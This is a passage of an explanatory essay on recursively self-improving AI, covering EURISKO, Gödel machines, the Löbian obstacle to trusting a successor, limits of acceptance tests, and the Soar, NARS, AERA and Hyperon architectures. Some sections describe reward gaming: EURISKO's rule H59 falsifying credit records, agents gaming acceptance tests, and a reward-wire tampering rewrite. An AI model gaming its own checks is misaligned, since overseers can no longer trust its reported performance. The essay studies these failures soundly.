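The chip work used about ten times as much computing as the fleet work. It produced a device that performed two logical operations at once, and a very small memory cell that worked best on a Möbius strip, a loop with a half-twist. Lenat traced the memory cell to a bug that EURISKO had created by deleting part of a test, which made the program treat the left and right edges of the chip as neighbours.

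In mathematics, EURISKO evaluated about 1,000 new concepts over 500 hours and found 200 interesting ones. These included 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat also reported that a simulation of biological evolution made almost no progress with random mutations but progressed rapidly when heuristics guided the mutations. One such heuristic changed two traits together if they had changed together in earlier successes.

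Lenat also wrote units for about half of EURISKO's own functions, so that it could work on its own code. EURISKO found that Lisp, the programming language it ran on, had two tests for equality, one faster but stricter than the other. It swapped one for the other throughout its code. Most of the changes were useless or caused errors, but a few were improvements. Lenat compared a large program to a structure in unstable equilibrium, which almost any random change will upset. EURISKO changed functions successfully only when Lenat had already divided them into slots.

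### The rule that claimed credit for other rules' work

One of the first heuristics EURISKO wrote, H59, soon had a Worth rating of nearly 999. Lenat was excited, but couldn't see what made it so good. When he watched it run, he found that whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so EURISKO gave it part of the credit. In Lenat's earlier account of what seems to be the same rule, it did nothing else.

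EURISKO generated many rules and favoured those with a high Worth, so a rule that raised its own Worth, as H59 did, would do well even if it was useless. Johnson described H59 as a rule that had "learned how to cheat", though it did not need to aim at a high score to get one. Some language-model agents have since gamed their acceptance tests in comparable ways.

This was hard to prevent because EURISKO's rules had access to all of its code and could have changed any safeguard that Lenat added. He eventually put a small "meta-level" of code where the rest of the system couldn't modify it.

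H59 had falsified the records that the formula for Worth used, without changing the formula itself. A system that can edit its own acceptance test can therefore corrupt it in at least two ways, by changing the scoring code or by falsifying the records that the code uses. Protecting the code prevents only the first, so the records must also be protected or confirmed by a separate check.

Lenat's protected core is also a practical argument for keeping Baum's auctioneer fixed, which Yudkowsky had thought made little difference. But a system can't repair a test it isn't allowed to change. If Worth rewarded the wrong things, someone outside the program had to notice, as Lenat did with H59.

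Another EURISKO heuristic was that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. By luck, EURISKO applied this heuristic to the heuristic itself early on and deleted it. Otherwise, EURISKO could have deleted many good heuristics first.

### Why small changes worked in mathematics

Researchers disputed how much AM's success had shown. In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that the techniques behind AM's impressive results were obscure, and that Lenat's description didn't always match what the program seemed to do. This made it hard for other researchers to build on the work.

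In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown responded with an explanation centred on how the programs represented concepts. Lenat had already given the main argument in his 1983 paper. AM stored the definition of each concept as a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. The program for "set of sets" checked that an object and each of its elements were sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list", it got a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept.

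Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so many useful mathematical ideas can be written as short Lisp programs. Small changes to one such program often produced another useful idea, even though AM didn't understand what the changes meant. AM was searching through short Lisp programs, and Lenat conceded that this made its success look "much more like a fluke". As AM built new concepts out of earlier ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes to them were much less likely to produce anything meaningful.

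This answers part of the criticism by giving a reason why AM's simple methods worked, but it concedes another part by attributing much of the success to a language that other people had designed.

The advantage didn't carry over to heuristics because they aren't naturally short Lisp programs. Early versions of EURISKO gave each heuristic one large block of code for its conditions and another for its actions, some over a page long. A random change to a block that size almost always made the heuristic useless or harmful. Over six years, Lenat and his colleagues broke the blocks into dozens of specialised slots, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three. Changes then began to produce good heuristics much more often.

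With the right slots, a new heuristic could be as short as a single entry. Lenat gives the example of two slots, one listing the concepts used to define a new concept and the other listing concepts likely to have interesting connections with it. EURISKO detected that the same entries tended to appear in both, and added one link between the slots. That link amounted to a new rule to look for conjectures connecting a concept to those used in its definition.

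The slots also had to keep changing, because new subjects needed new vocabulary. EURISKO created about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found, but people had designed much of the vocabulary that made its changes meaningful. EURISKO's ability to meet Yudkowsky's requirement that an AI be able to use and improve what it creates therefore depended on a representation that people had spent years adjusting.

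Ken Haase, a researcher at MIT, rebuilt much of AM and EURISKO while developing his own discovery program, Cyrano. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), he argues that a discovery program gets stuck unless it can use its new concepts to build the next ones.

His main example is CANONIZE, the heuristic that had given AM its numbers. It converted every list into a list of identical tokens, so any two lists of the same length became equal, and a list of five tokens could stand for the number five. Lenat recognised these lists as numbers, but AM treated them as lists with no further structure. CANONIZE could detect only a few predefined ways of grouping objects, none of which applied to what it had just produced, and AM used it only once.

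Haase's version in Cyrano defined the number five as the class of all lists with five elements, which the program could group again. He expected this to lead to further discoveries, such as fractions, but Cyrano had not yet made them when he wrote.

The two explanations are compatible. Lenat's explanation is about how often a change produces something useful, and Haase's is about whether the program can then build on the result. Either problem could stop recursive self-improvement even if every change passed its acceptance test. Neither explanation has been tested cleanly. EURISKO's slots, heuristics and subject matter all changed over the same six years, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the slots.

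### What the source code can settle

Most of this history depends on Lenat's own reports, which don't always agree. He gave the size of the 1981 fleet as 93 ships out of a permitted 95 in one paper and 96 out of 100 in another. His two accounts of the replaced "and" also differ, though they may describe separate events. In the 1982 paper, the altered rule flooded the program with tasks, while in the 1983 paper, a rule called H12 underwent a similar change and merely became useless.

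After Lenat died in 2023, copies of the source code for both programs were found in an archive from Stanford's AI laboratory, and enthusiasts got EURISKO running again. Researchers no longer have to rely on the papers to see how the programs stored and changed their rules. The code alone can't confirm the tournament results or the 60/40 split, because those runs also depended on which rules Lenat deleted and rewarded each morning.

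## Can a machine prove that a change to itself is an improvement?

EURISKO judged its rules by a score that one of those rules falsified, and Lenat still had to review the new rules each morning. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, proposed a much stricter test. His Gödel machine can rewrite any of its own code, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite will make it more successful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 showed how to write mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

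### What the machine reasons from

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. The problem solver interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code and a proof that running the rewrite would be useful.

The proofs start from axioms, which are statements the machine treats as true without proving them. Besides the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability, these describe:

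- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the contents of the memory;
- the environment, meaning which inputs could follow from the machine's actions. These axioms can be loose (the world follows some computable process) or strict (the world is completely predictable);
- the utility function, which measures success, usually by adding up rewards. One axiom might state that the total rises by 3 whenever a certain input arrives;
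- the machine's own initial program, including the proof searcher.

The last item is possible, though it may look circular, because a program can contain a full description of itself, just as some programs print their own code. The machine can also read part of its memory and add what it finds to a proof, which is useful because running a program is sometimes the quickest way to learn its output.

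The searcher can extend a proof only with a small set of instructions, which add an axiom, a valid inference from earlier lines, or a checked observation of the machine's memory. A rule like H59, which credited itself with other rules' discoveries, could not insert a false line.

### Switching now or searching longer

The standard utility function, u, is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. Before it runs a rewrite, the machine must prove that:

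u(switch at t₁) > u(keep searching at t₁)

The time t₁ is slightly in the future, because checking the proof and preparing the switch take time. If t₁ has not passed when the machine finds a proof, it changes one bit of its memory from 0 to 1, waits until t₁, and hands control to the rewrite. The rewrite can then replace almost everything, including the proof searcher.

The option to keep searching includes every rewrite the searcher might find later, so the machine compares installing the rewrite it has now with its whole future if it keeps searching instead. Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 point per step. It has found rewrite A, which would earn 1.5 points per step. After 100 more steps of searching, it would find rewrite B, which earns 2 points per step. Installing either rewrite takes 20 steps, during which the machine earns nothing and doesn't search.

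| Choice | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Never rewrite anything | 1,000 |
| Install A now and delete the searcher | 980 × 1.5 = 1,470 |
| Keep searching, then install B | 100 + 880 × 2 = 1,860 |
| Install A now, keep searching, then install B | 100 × 1.5 + 860 × 2 = 1,870 |

If A deletes the searcher to save computing time, the machine will never find B. A test that only compared A with the current program would accept A, because 1,470 is more than 1,000. The Gödel machine has to compare 1,470 with 1,860, so it keeps searching. If A leaves the searcher in place, the total is 1,870 and the machine should switch at once.

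A real machine would have no guarantee of finding B. Suppose it has some chance of finding B in the next 100 steps of searching, and if it doesn't, it installs A then, for a total of 1,420. If the chance of finding B is above about 11%, waiting is better than immediately installing the version of A that deletes the searcher. To justify installing that version now, the machine must prove that the chance is lower, which is a claim about its own proof searcher.

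Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that if the axioms are consistent, running an accepted rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one. The rewrite is therefore optimal relative to the machine's utility function, axioms and searcher. A far better program may exist that the searcher would find too late or not at all. Consistent axioms can also be false, so if the hardware axioms left out a memory fault, a valid proof could support a harmful rewrite.

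The inequality also protects the machine's goals. A Gödel machine can replace its utility function only if the replacement scores higher under the old one. If a robot's utility function counts delivered parcels, a rewrite that made it count button presses instead would lead the robot to deliver fewer parcels, and so would score lower under the old function. But this protects the goal only as the axioms define it. If they define success as a signal on an input wire, a rewrite that led the robot to tamper with the wire could satisfy the inequality. Schmidhuber accepts that where the reward comes from repeating one action as fast as possible, the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

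### Why useful proofs are hard to find

The searcher tries programs that write proofs, and gives more time to the shorter ones. If the programming language has K instructions, a program of length l gets about 1/Kˡ of the search time. Schmidhuber proves that if some program can write the required proof in f steps, the search takes at most a constant multiple of f steps. If the language has 10 instructions and the successful program is 20 instructions long, the constant is 10²⁰. A proof that takes 1,000 steps to write could then take about 10²³ steps to find, or three million years at a billion steps per second.

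Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine can speed up its own searcher, whereas earlier methods with a fixed searcher could not reduce their constant slowdowns. However, the original slow searcher has to find the first of these improvements. He also argues that some proofs should be easy, because the machine only has to show which side of the inequality is larger, without calculating either. For example, it might quickly prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the short time the change takes. Yampolskiy's self-optimising program made gains of this kind, but they soon ran out.

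The environment axioms raise a different problem. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that an agent based on proof must assume how likely different environments are. The book argues that these assumptions are arbitrary, so the agent's proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations. The objection is stronger for rewrites whose benefit depends on the environment. The machine needs correct assumptions about a city to prove that a new way of exploring it will earn more reward, whereas it mostly needs correct axioms about its own hardware to prove that a new sorting routine gives the same results in less time.

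Some useful rewrites have no proof. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the statement that a rewrite is useful can be one of them. Schmidhuber was not worried by this, because he thought people couldn't do much without a proof either, but people often adopt improvements that they have tested but not proved. His earlier learning programs used a "success-story algorithm", which tried out self-modifications and undid those that were not followed by faster reward. The more recent Darwin Gödel Machine also replaces proof with benchmark tests of a coding agent.

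Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber took steps towards implementing a Gödel machine in two papers from 2011 and 2012. They built a virtual machine, or simulated computer, that could run self-referential code, and described how different kinds of proof search would lead to a family of Gödel machines. This work dealt mainly with how a program can inspect and change itself while it runs, and did not make the search for useful proofs practical.

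### Why an agent can't simply trust its successor

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a further difficulty that affects even a machine with unlimited computing power. Their paper, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, was about "tiling" agents. These agents approve the construction of successors with similar reasoning and goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

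Yudkowsky's announcement of the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, explains that he wanted something like proof because small risks of catastrophe add up over many self-modifications. If each modification carries an independent 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 modifications is about 63%. With a chain of proofs, the risk is mainly that the axioms are false, and if they are true, each further step adds almost no risk. He also expected early self-modification to happen inside a computer chip, where events are predictable enough for proofs to be realistic.

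The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal system that includes arithmetic, and let P be any statement in it. Löb's theorem says:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

Löb showed that T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only for statements P that it can already prove, even though the claim is just that T's proofs are reliable.

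The argument uses a self-referential sentence S, defined as "if T proves S, then P". If T proves S, then T also proves that it proves S, and from these two results it proves P. This reasoning can be carried out within T, so T proves "if T proves S, then T proves P". Now suppose T also proves "if T proves P, then P". Then T proves "if T proves S, then P", which is S. Since T proves S, it also proves that it proves S, and therefore it proves P.

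Suppose an agent acts only if T proves that the action will achieve its goal, and it is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T but thinks faster. The agent can prove that whenever its successor acts, T proves that the action will achieve the goal. To conclude that the action will achieve the goal, the agent must infer that the statement is true from the fact that T proves it. By Löb's theorem, T allows that inference only for actions that the agent can already prove will achieve the goal.

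The first agent would therefore have to check each of its successor's actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. A programmer whose chess program plays better than she does can't check all its moves beforehand, so she has to trust it because of how it works. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this requirement the Vingean principle.

One workaround is to give the first agent an extra axiom stating that T is reliable. That agent can then trust a successor that uses T, but the successor can trust only agents that use a system weaker than T, so each generation can prove less than the one before.

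The obstacle also affects a Gödel machine. Schmidhuber points out that a proof in favour of a rewrite automatically covers any later rewrites it leads to. This makes the proof harder to find, because the machine has to show that those later rewrites will be good too, and it can't rely on a general rule that whatever its axioms prove is true.

### Partial answers

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents that avoid this loss of strength. As *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains, each agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a set level of deductive power. But these agents reason with certainty, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left open how to extend the constructions properly to agents that reason with probabilities or have limited computing power. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests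 letting the second agent think but not act, so that the first agent still authorises each action. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The proposal gives up some of the delegation that made the second agent useful.

Other researchers have changed the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they include self-referential sentences, and it offers two replacements that avoid the problem. These describe what an agent can consistently know or believe, but an agent would still need a way to decide which successor to build.

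Several proposals replace certainty with probability. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, as long as it tolerates a very small error. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* describes this as a partial way around the obstacle. The goal is then approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, rather than exact self-verification.

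*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, describes a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved, and revises them as it computes for longer. It treats the probabilities as market prices, and sets them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The algorithm comes to rely on its own later probabilities. If it learned only that it would later give a statement a high probability, it would give the statement a high probability now. This guarantee holds only in the long run, and it covers the beliefs of one algorithm that runs for longer, not the actions of a redesigned successor. The published algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

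*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs for agents that maximise expected utility and so don't have to prove that each action will succeed. These agents choose the response they would have wanted to commit to before they knew their situation. An agent that chooses its responses to every possible situation in a single calculation has no reason to prefer modifying itself, provided that the outcome depends only on its behaviour and not on how it thinks. But this agent does no new thinking later, so the result doesn't show that it can trust decisions it couldn't predict.

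An agent that chooses one response at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a green or a red button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice, and nothing for a mixture. If the agent thinks the probability that its other choice is red is above two-thirds, it will press red, even though green twice pays more. Demski and colleagues can prove self-trust for this agent if they assume that such coordination failures never arise, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". They then explore narrower assumptions, such as limiting each self-modification to a single response.

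A full solution to the self-trust problem might still preserve the wrong goals. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the problem as one case of delegating to a more intelligent successor, and points out that the person or AI delegating may not fully understand their own goals.

### What tests and teachers can establish

Most systems that modify themselves use tests instead of proofs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no automatic acceptance test can be perfect in general. A perfect test would always finish, accept every improvement and reject everything else. For any proposed test, the paper constructs a program that runs the test on itself and then makes the result incorrect, by giving the wrong answer to its task if the test accepts it and the right answer if the test rejects it.

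The same limit applies to a test that only has to pick one improvement from a series of proposals, and to a test that makes random choices and is wrong at most a third of the time. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is old. Their program is also contrived, but a system that can predict its acceptance test could exploit the test in a similar way. The Gödel machine avoids the contradiction because it doesn't accept every improvement. If its axioms are true, everything it accepts is an improvement by its own utility function, but it rejects good rewrites that it can't prove are improvements.

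Designers can get around the limit by capping how long each candidate runs and how many candidates there are. The test can then run them all, but its guarantees cover only what happens within the cap. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of rewrites that each raise the capped score but lower the true one. An hour-long test might similarly accept a series of programs that each do better than the one before in the first hour and worse after that.

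An agent can also learn from a teacher who knows the answers. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) asks when such an agent can stop consulting its teacher and still be certain of being right. The theory builds on relative computability, the study of which problems a machine could solve if it could look up answers from a given source. If an agent computes all its revisions from one source, no rewrite of itself or even of its method of improvement will let it solve a problem that is uncomputable from that source. Lu does not treat this as a limit on practical improvement, because rewriting can still make the agent faster or help it find the right solution.

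In Lu's main example, a teacher has a hidden rule about the last three binary digits of a number. The rule selects some of these digits and gives 1 if an odd number of the selected digits are ones, and 0 otherwise. Suppose it selects the last two digits. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110 in binary) and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. A rule that selected only the first of the three digits would give the same answers, but the two rules disagree about the number 1. The question about 6 was wasted because the answers for 3 and 5 already determined its answer. If the agent asks about 1 instead, only one rule fits, and the agent no longer needs the teacher.

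Lu proves that for rules of this kind, the agent needs at most one question for each independent feature of the input, and no method can guarantee fewer. The agent can keep rewriting the program that chooses its questions. A protected check rejects any question whose answer the agent could already work out, and if the program proposes nothing useful, the agent takes a question from a prepared list. The guarantee relies on a part that the agent can't change, like Lenat's meta-level.

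It also relies on someone supplying a list of questions that covers every feature. Lu proves that no general procedure can produce this list from the code that computes the features. For example, a feature might stay at 0 unless some other computation finishes. To tell whether the feature ever matters, the agent would have to know whether that computation finishes, and Turing proved that no program can decide this in every case. The list is easy to produce for simple features such as binary digits. The guarantee also assumes that the teacher never makes a mistake and that the agent knows in advance what kind of rule to look for.

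Lu's experiments compare requiring complete certainty with accepting a low error rate. In one condition, only 1% of the inputs came from the full range of possibilities, and the rest came from a narrower set. A statistical test that aimed for an error rate of at most 2% let the agent stop consulting its teacher in 90.67% of trials. The agent's average error rate was then 0.335%, though it could still be wrong about some rare inputs. When the agent waited for random inputs to cover every feature, it could stop in only 4.83% of trials, because the rare inputs seldom appeared. When it used the list of questions, it could always stop after asking one question per feature.

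In a second experiment, Lu let the agent revise the program that chose its questions and then changed which inputs were common. During learning, an agent with 12 features could be certain of the answers to an average of 49.7% of inputs, compared with 9.4% when its questioning program stayed fixed. A simpler method that chose the most informative question from the current sample did better than the self-revising program and used less computation.

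## How much of themselves can later cognitive architectures change?

A Gödel machine may rewrite almost any part of itself, but each rewrite first requires a proof, and nobody has found a practical way to produce one. Most builders of cognitive architectures instead fix some parts of the system permanently and let it change the others without proof. Soar, NARS, AERA and Hyperon (the successor to OpenCog) all work this way, but their designers fixed different parts.

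| Architecture | What the programmers fix | What it learns while running | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soar (as of 1990) | How it chooses actions and how it forms new rules | If-then rules | It can add rules, but can't read, edit or delete them |
| NARS | The rules of its logic | Beliefs, each with a measure of the evidence for it | Any belief, including those its users supplied |
| AERA | Its top-level goals and the program that runs everything else | Small models of cause and effect | It can add and delete models |
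| Hyperon | The MeTTa language and the software that runs it | Facts, rules and programs | In principle, most of its own programs |

### How Soar turns solved problems into rules

Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began developing Soar in the 1980s. They wanted a system capable of general intelligence, and they hypothesized that all its learning could be based on one simple mechanism, called chunking. *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) describes how chunking works and when it goes wrong.

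Soar stores its knowledge of how to act as if-then rules. Its working memory holds the current goal and situation. In each cycle, every rule whose conditions match working memory fires. Some of these rules propose actions, others state preferences between them, and a fixed procedure then chooses an action.

Sometimes the preferences don't settle the choice. One of Soar's test problems was the eight-puzzle, which has eight numbered tiles in a 3 × 3 frame. The player slides tiles into the empty cell until they match a target arrangement. If the empty cell is in a corner, two tiles can move into it. When no rule prefers either move, Soar learns one as follows:

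1. Soar reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal, which is to decide between the two moves.
2. It works on the subgoal with its other rules. These compare the tiles with the target arrangement and favour a move that puts a tile in its proper place over one that takes a tile out of it. Suppose the first move turns out to be better. That preference is the result, and the subgoal ends.
3. Chunking traces back through the rules that fired, to find the facts from outside the subgoal that the result depended on. It writes a new rule with those facts as its conditions and the result as its action. It also replaces some specific objects with variables, so that the rule can apply to other cases.
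4. When a similar choice comes up again, the new rule fires and states the preference directly. Soar skips the subgoal.

Chunking never edits, replaces or deletes a rule, and Soar can't read its own rules. This prevents one rule from tampering with another, a constant risk in EURISKO, but it also means Soar can't repair a bad rule. It can at most learn another rule that overrides it. In Yudkowsky's terms, chunking is weak self-improvement. A new rule can shorten work on later subgoals and so help Soar learn the next rule sooner, but the procedure that makes the rules stays the same.

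*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains that current versions of Soar have the same cycle of impasses and subgoals. They also store facts and memories of past events. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025) describes a Soar agent that learns words from a human instructor. When the agent learns a new verb, chunking creates a rule for carrying it out, which the agent can use immediately. Programmers usually write the rules that an agent starts with, though *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to write Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language.

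### Why a new rule can slow Soar down

A learned rule saves steps, but Soar has to keep checking whether the rule's conditions match working memory. If the checking takes more time than the rule saves, learning makes the system slower. Researchers call this the utility problem, and Tambe and colleagues call these rules "expensive chunks".

Suppose a rule detects two-step routes on a map from the agent's current point. The agent is at B, which connects to C, D and E. C and D both connect to A, while E is a dead end. To match the rule, Soar has to check C, D and E, and it finds two routes to A. One route might have been enough, but Soar's matching procedure always finds every match, and it can't use Soar's knowledge of the map to skip unpromising points.

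This takes little time for two steps. But if every point had three onward connections, a rule for ten-step routes would produce 3 + 3² + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,572 partial matches. While working on a subgoal, Soar can use its knowledge to search only the promising routes, but once it has a rule for the route, the matching procedure searches all of them.

Tambe and colleagues compared Soar's performance before and after chunking on eight tasks, and found expensive chunks in four. These are the results for two tasks without expensive chunks and two with them:

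| Task | Rules learned | Number of actions | Time per action | Total matching time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6 times fewer | 1.1 times longer | 10.3 times shorter |
| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 6.2 times fewer | 1.2 times longer | 5.2 times shorter |
| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 6.5 times fewer | 6.7 times longer | About the same |
| Magic square | 5 | 6.6 times fewer | 25 times longer | 4 times longer |

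Of the several dozen tasks researchers had tried in Soar by then, only these four were known to have expensive chunks. The problem was rare, but five new rules made Soar four times slower on the magic square.

Checking a rule's conditions in a better order made the slow chunks two to three times faster, but finding the best order could take an hour for a single rule. Tambe and colleagues preferred to restrict what Soar could represent. Most of the extra matches come from attributes with several values, such as a point with three connections. If programmers avoid these attributes, the time to check a rule grows only in proportion to its number of conditions, but they have to describe each task in a more limited language. Like EURISKO, Soar learned well only when people had chosen a suitable representation.

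Chunking also has no acceptance test that weighs the computation a rule needs against its benefit. Researchers working on similar systems added such tests, but Tambe and colleagues wanted every rule to need so little computation that Soar could safely keep them all. Many such rules together can still need a lot of computation. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* distinguishes this "average growth effect" from the expensive-rule problem. The effect matters for any system that keeps learning, and by the early 1990s one Soar program had already learned more than 10,000 rules.

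### Why NARS can revise its beliefs but not its logic

The computer scientist Pei Wang designed the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, or NARS, on the assumption that an intelligent system must always act without enough knowledge or computing power. According to *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021), this means that NARS works in real time, accepts new input at any moment, and has fixed processing power and storage.

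Logical systems usually start from fixed axioms. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) describes an idealised version of Wang's logic in which the axioms are a finite set of given statements. A statement is true if it belongs to this set or follows from it, and false otherwise. NARS replaces true and false with a measure of how much evidence supports each statement, and calculates how much support the premises give each conclusion it draws.

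*DriftScript* (2026) gives the example of a rule that the light turns off if it is on and the agent presses the switch. If the agent presses the switch and the light stays on, an ordinary logical system has a contradiction. NARS counts the event as evidence against the rule and can keep using the rule with less support. According to *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016), NARS copes with limited knowledge by repeatedly re-evaluating evidence in this way.

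NARS can therefore revise anything it believes about the world, but its rules of inference stay fixed. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* examines a paradox in how the logic handles goals and proposes an extension to resolve it. NARS could not have made this change itself, because it can't revise its own logic.

### Why AERA has to build itself

Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University went further, arguing that programmers can't build a general intelligence by hand. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) sets out the argument. Engineers normally describe a machine's environment and task in advance, then write code for both, but nobody can fully describe a complex environment that keeps changing. As a system has to handle more situations, its programmers have to write more knowledge, until they can't keep up. The system must therefore start from a small seed and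 write most of its own knowledge from experience, an approach Thórisson calls constructivist AI.

This is a good argument for learning, but it supports neural networks just as much as designed architectures. Their design, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture (AERA), differs from a neural network in that it learns small pieces of code, called models, which it can run, monitor and delete one at a time.

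Each model links a cause to an effect. AERA uses it to predict the effect when it observes the cause, and to make the cause a subgoal when the effect is a goal. In one of the paper's examples, the goal is to take a bus to Reykjavik University, and the system starts with a model in which any bus goes there. Two yellow buses on line 19 reach the university, but yellow buses on lines 14 and 15 don't. The two successful buses differ only in their licence plates, so AERA generalises from them to a condition that requires a yellow bus on line 19 with any plate.

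AERA learns when it is surprised, either because a prediction fails or because a goal comes about unexpectedly. It looks at what happened beforehand, sets aside whatever its existing models already used, and builds new models from the rest. It assumes that earlier events may have caused later ones, which Nivel and colleagues describe as closer to guessing than to proving. Later predictions then serve as the acceptance test. If a model has made e predictions and e⁺ of them were correct, then:

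reliability = e⁺ / (e + 1)

A new model that has been right once has a reliability of 0.5, while one that has been right 95 times out of 100 has a reliability of about 0.94. Other things being equal, AERA runs its most reliable models first, so a new model has little influence until it has built up a record. AERA eventually deletes models that keep failing.

Nivel and colleagues, including Schmidhuber and Steunebrink, offered this as a practical alternative to the Gödel machine's search for proofs. They argued that AERA needs no protection against destructive rewrites, because it changes only very small parts and soon replaces the bad ones. But AERA removes a bad model only after it has caused bad results. That is acceptable if mistakes do little harm, but Yudkowsky wanted proofs because a single mistake might be catastrophic. Nivel and colleagues also acknowledged that rewrites would be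 useless in an environment that was too deceptive.

AERA's designers prevented it from rewriting the part that manages its drives, the top-level goals programmers give it, because it might otherwise escape their constraints. It also can't rewrite the executive, the program that runs its models. But AERA has no separate module for learning or planning. Both result from many small programs working together, so its programmers designed less of its high-level organisation than Yudkowsky had thought necessary.

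### How AERA learned to conduct an interview

Nivel and colleagues tested an AERA system called S1 in two experiments. Two people talked in a simulated videoconference, where each saw the other as an animated figure. Motion sensors tracked their heads and arms, while software recognised their words and analysed the pitch and pauses of their speech. S1 received this data in real time and had to learn to take the place of either person.

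S1's seed contained basic commands such as grab, release and point, and simple models of what those commands do. It also contained categories such as colour and object type, and a few drives. One drive was to please the interviewer, which counted as achieved when the interviewer said "thank you" or asked a new question.

In the first experiment, the interviewer asked the other person to move coloured cubes and spheres around a table. S1 watched for about two and a half minutes, or 17 turns of conversation. S1 learned to work out which object the word "it" referred to and to connect "there" with a pointing gesture. It also learned that, as the interviewer, it could get an object moved by asking.

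The second experiment was an interview about recycling, with objects such as a glass bottle and a newspaper on the table. The participants used a vocabulary of 100 words. Nivel and colleagues gave S1 no grammar or list of permitted sentences. After observing for about 20 hours and 8,000 turns, S1 could take either role in the interview, with suitable sentences, gestures and timing.

Nivel and colleagues inspected videos of S1's conversations and found no errors in either experiment. A statistical analysis also found similar patterns of asking and answering whether or not S1 took part, although the patterns were somewhat more complex between two people. The best evidence that S1 had learned more than a fixed sequence came from interviews with a time limit. S1 had seen the interviewer interrupt near the end of an interview, but it had never seen long answers to the first questions. When S1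 was the interviewer and the other person deliberately gave such answers, S1 predicted that the interview would run over and interrupted.

However, the two people S1 watched were developers of the system, and S1 then talked to one of them, so the results don't show how well it would have talked with a stranger. Nivel and colleagues thought it would generalise to other people because nobody had followed a script, but they did not test this. They also did not give the same data to another learning system for comparison. The second task took about 480 times as much observation as the first, which they attributed to the much greater variety of sentences. This makes it hard to judge how well the method would scale to ordinary conversation.

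The experiments also left out the feature most relevant to recursive self-improvement. AERA records its own operation, so an AERA system could learn to predict and control its own behaviour, or that of another AERA system. Nivel and colleagues said they had built this feature and that it worked, but S1 didn't use it. S1's existing models affected which events it considered when it built new models, so earlier learning could have improved later learning, but Nivel and colleagues didn't measure whether it did. They also reported that AERA had trouble discovering hidden causes and couldn't devise experiments to fill gaps in its knowledge.

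### How Hyperon could rewrite its own programs

Hyperon would let a system change much more of itself. It is a redesign of OpenCog, a long-running project led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) say in *OpenCog Hyperon* that they rebuilt OpenCog from the ground up to make it easier to use and let it run at a larger scale.

Hyperon's central component is the Atomspace, a shared network of knowledge. Its nodes and links, called Atoms, can represent objects, relations, or steps in a program. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), many algorithms read and update the Atomspace and help each other when needed. Hyperon can also query neural networks, including language models, through a component called the Neural Space.

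Goertzel expects these algorithms to make up for each other's weaknesses, which he calls cognitive synergy. Suppose a logical reasoner has thousands of possible next steps and no good way to choose. A pattern-finding algorithm could search the Atomspace for steps that worked on similar problems and add the patterns it finds. The reasoner could then test whether those patterns have a plausible explanation or are coincidences.

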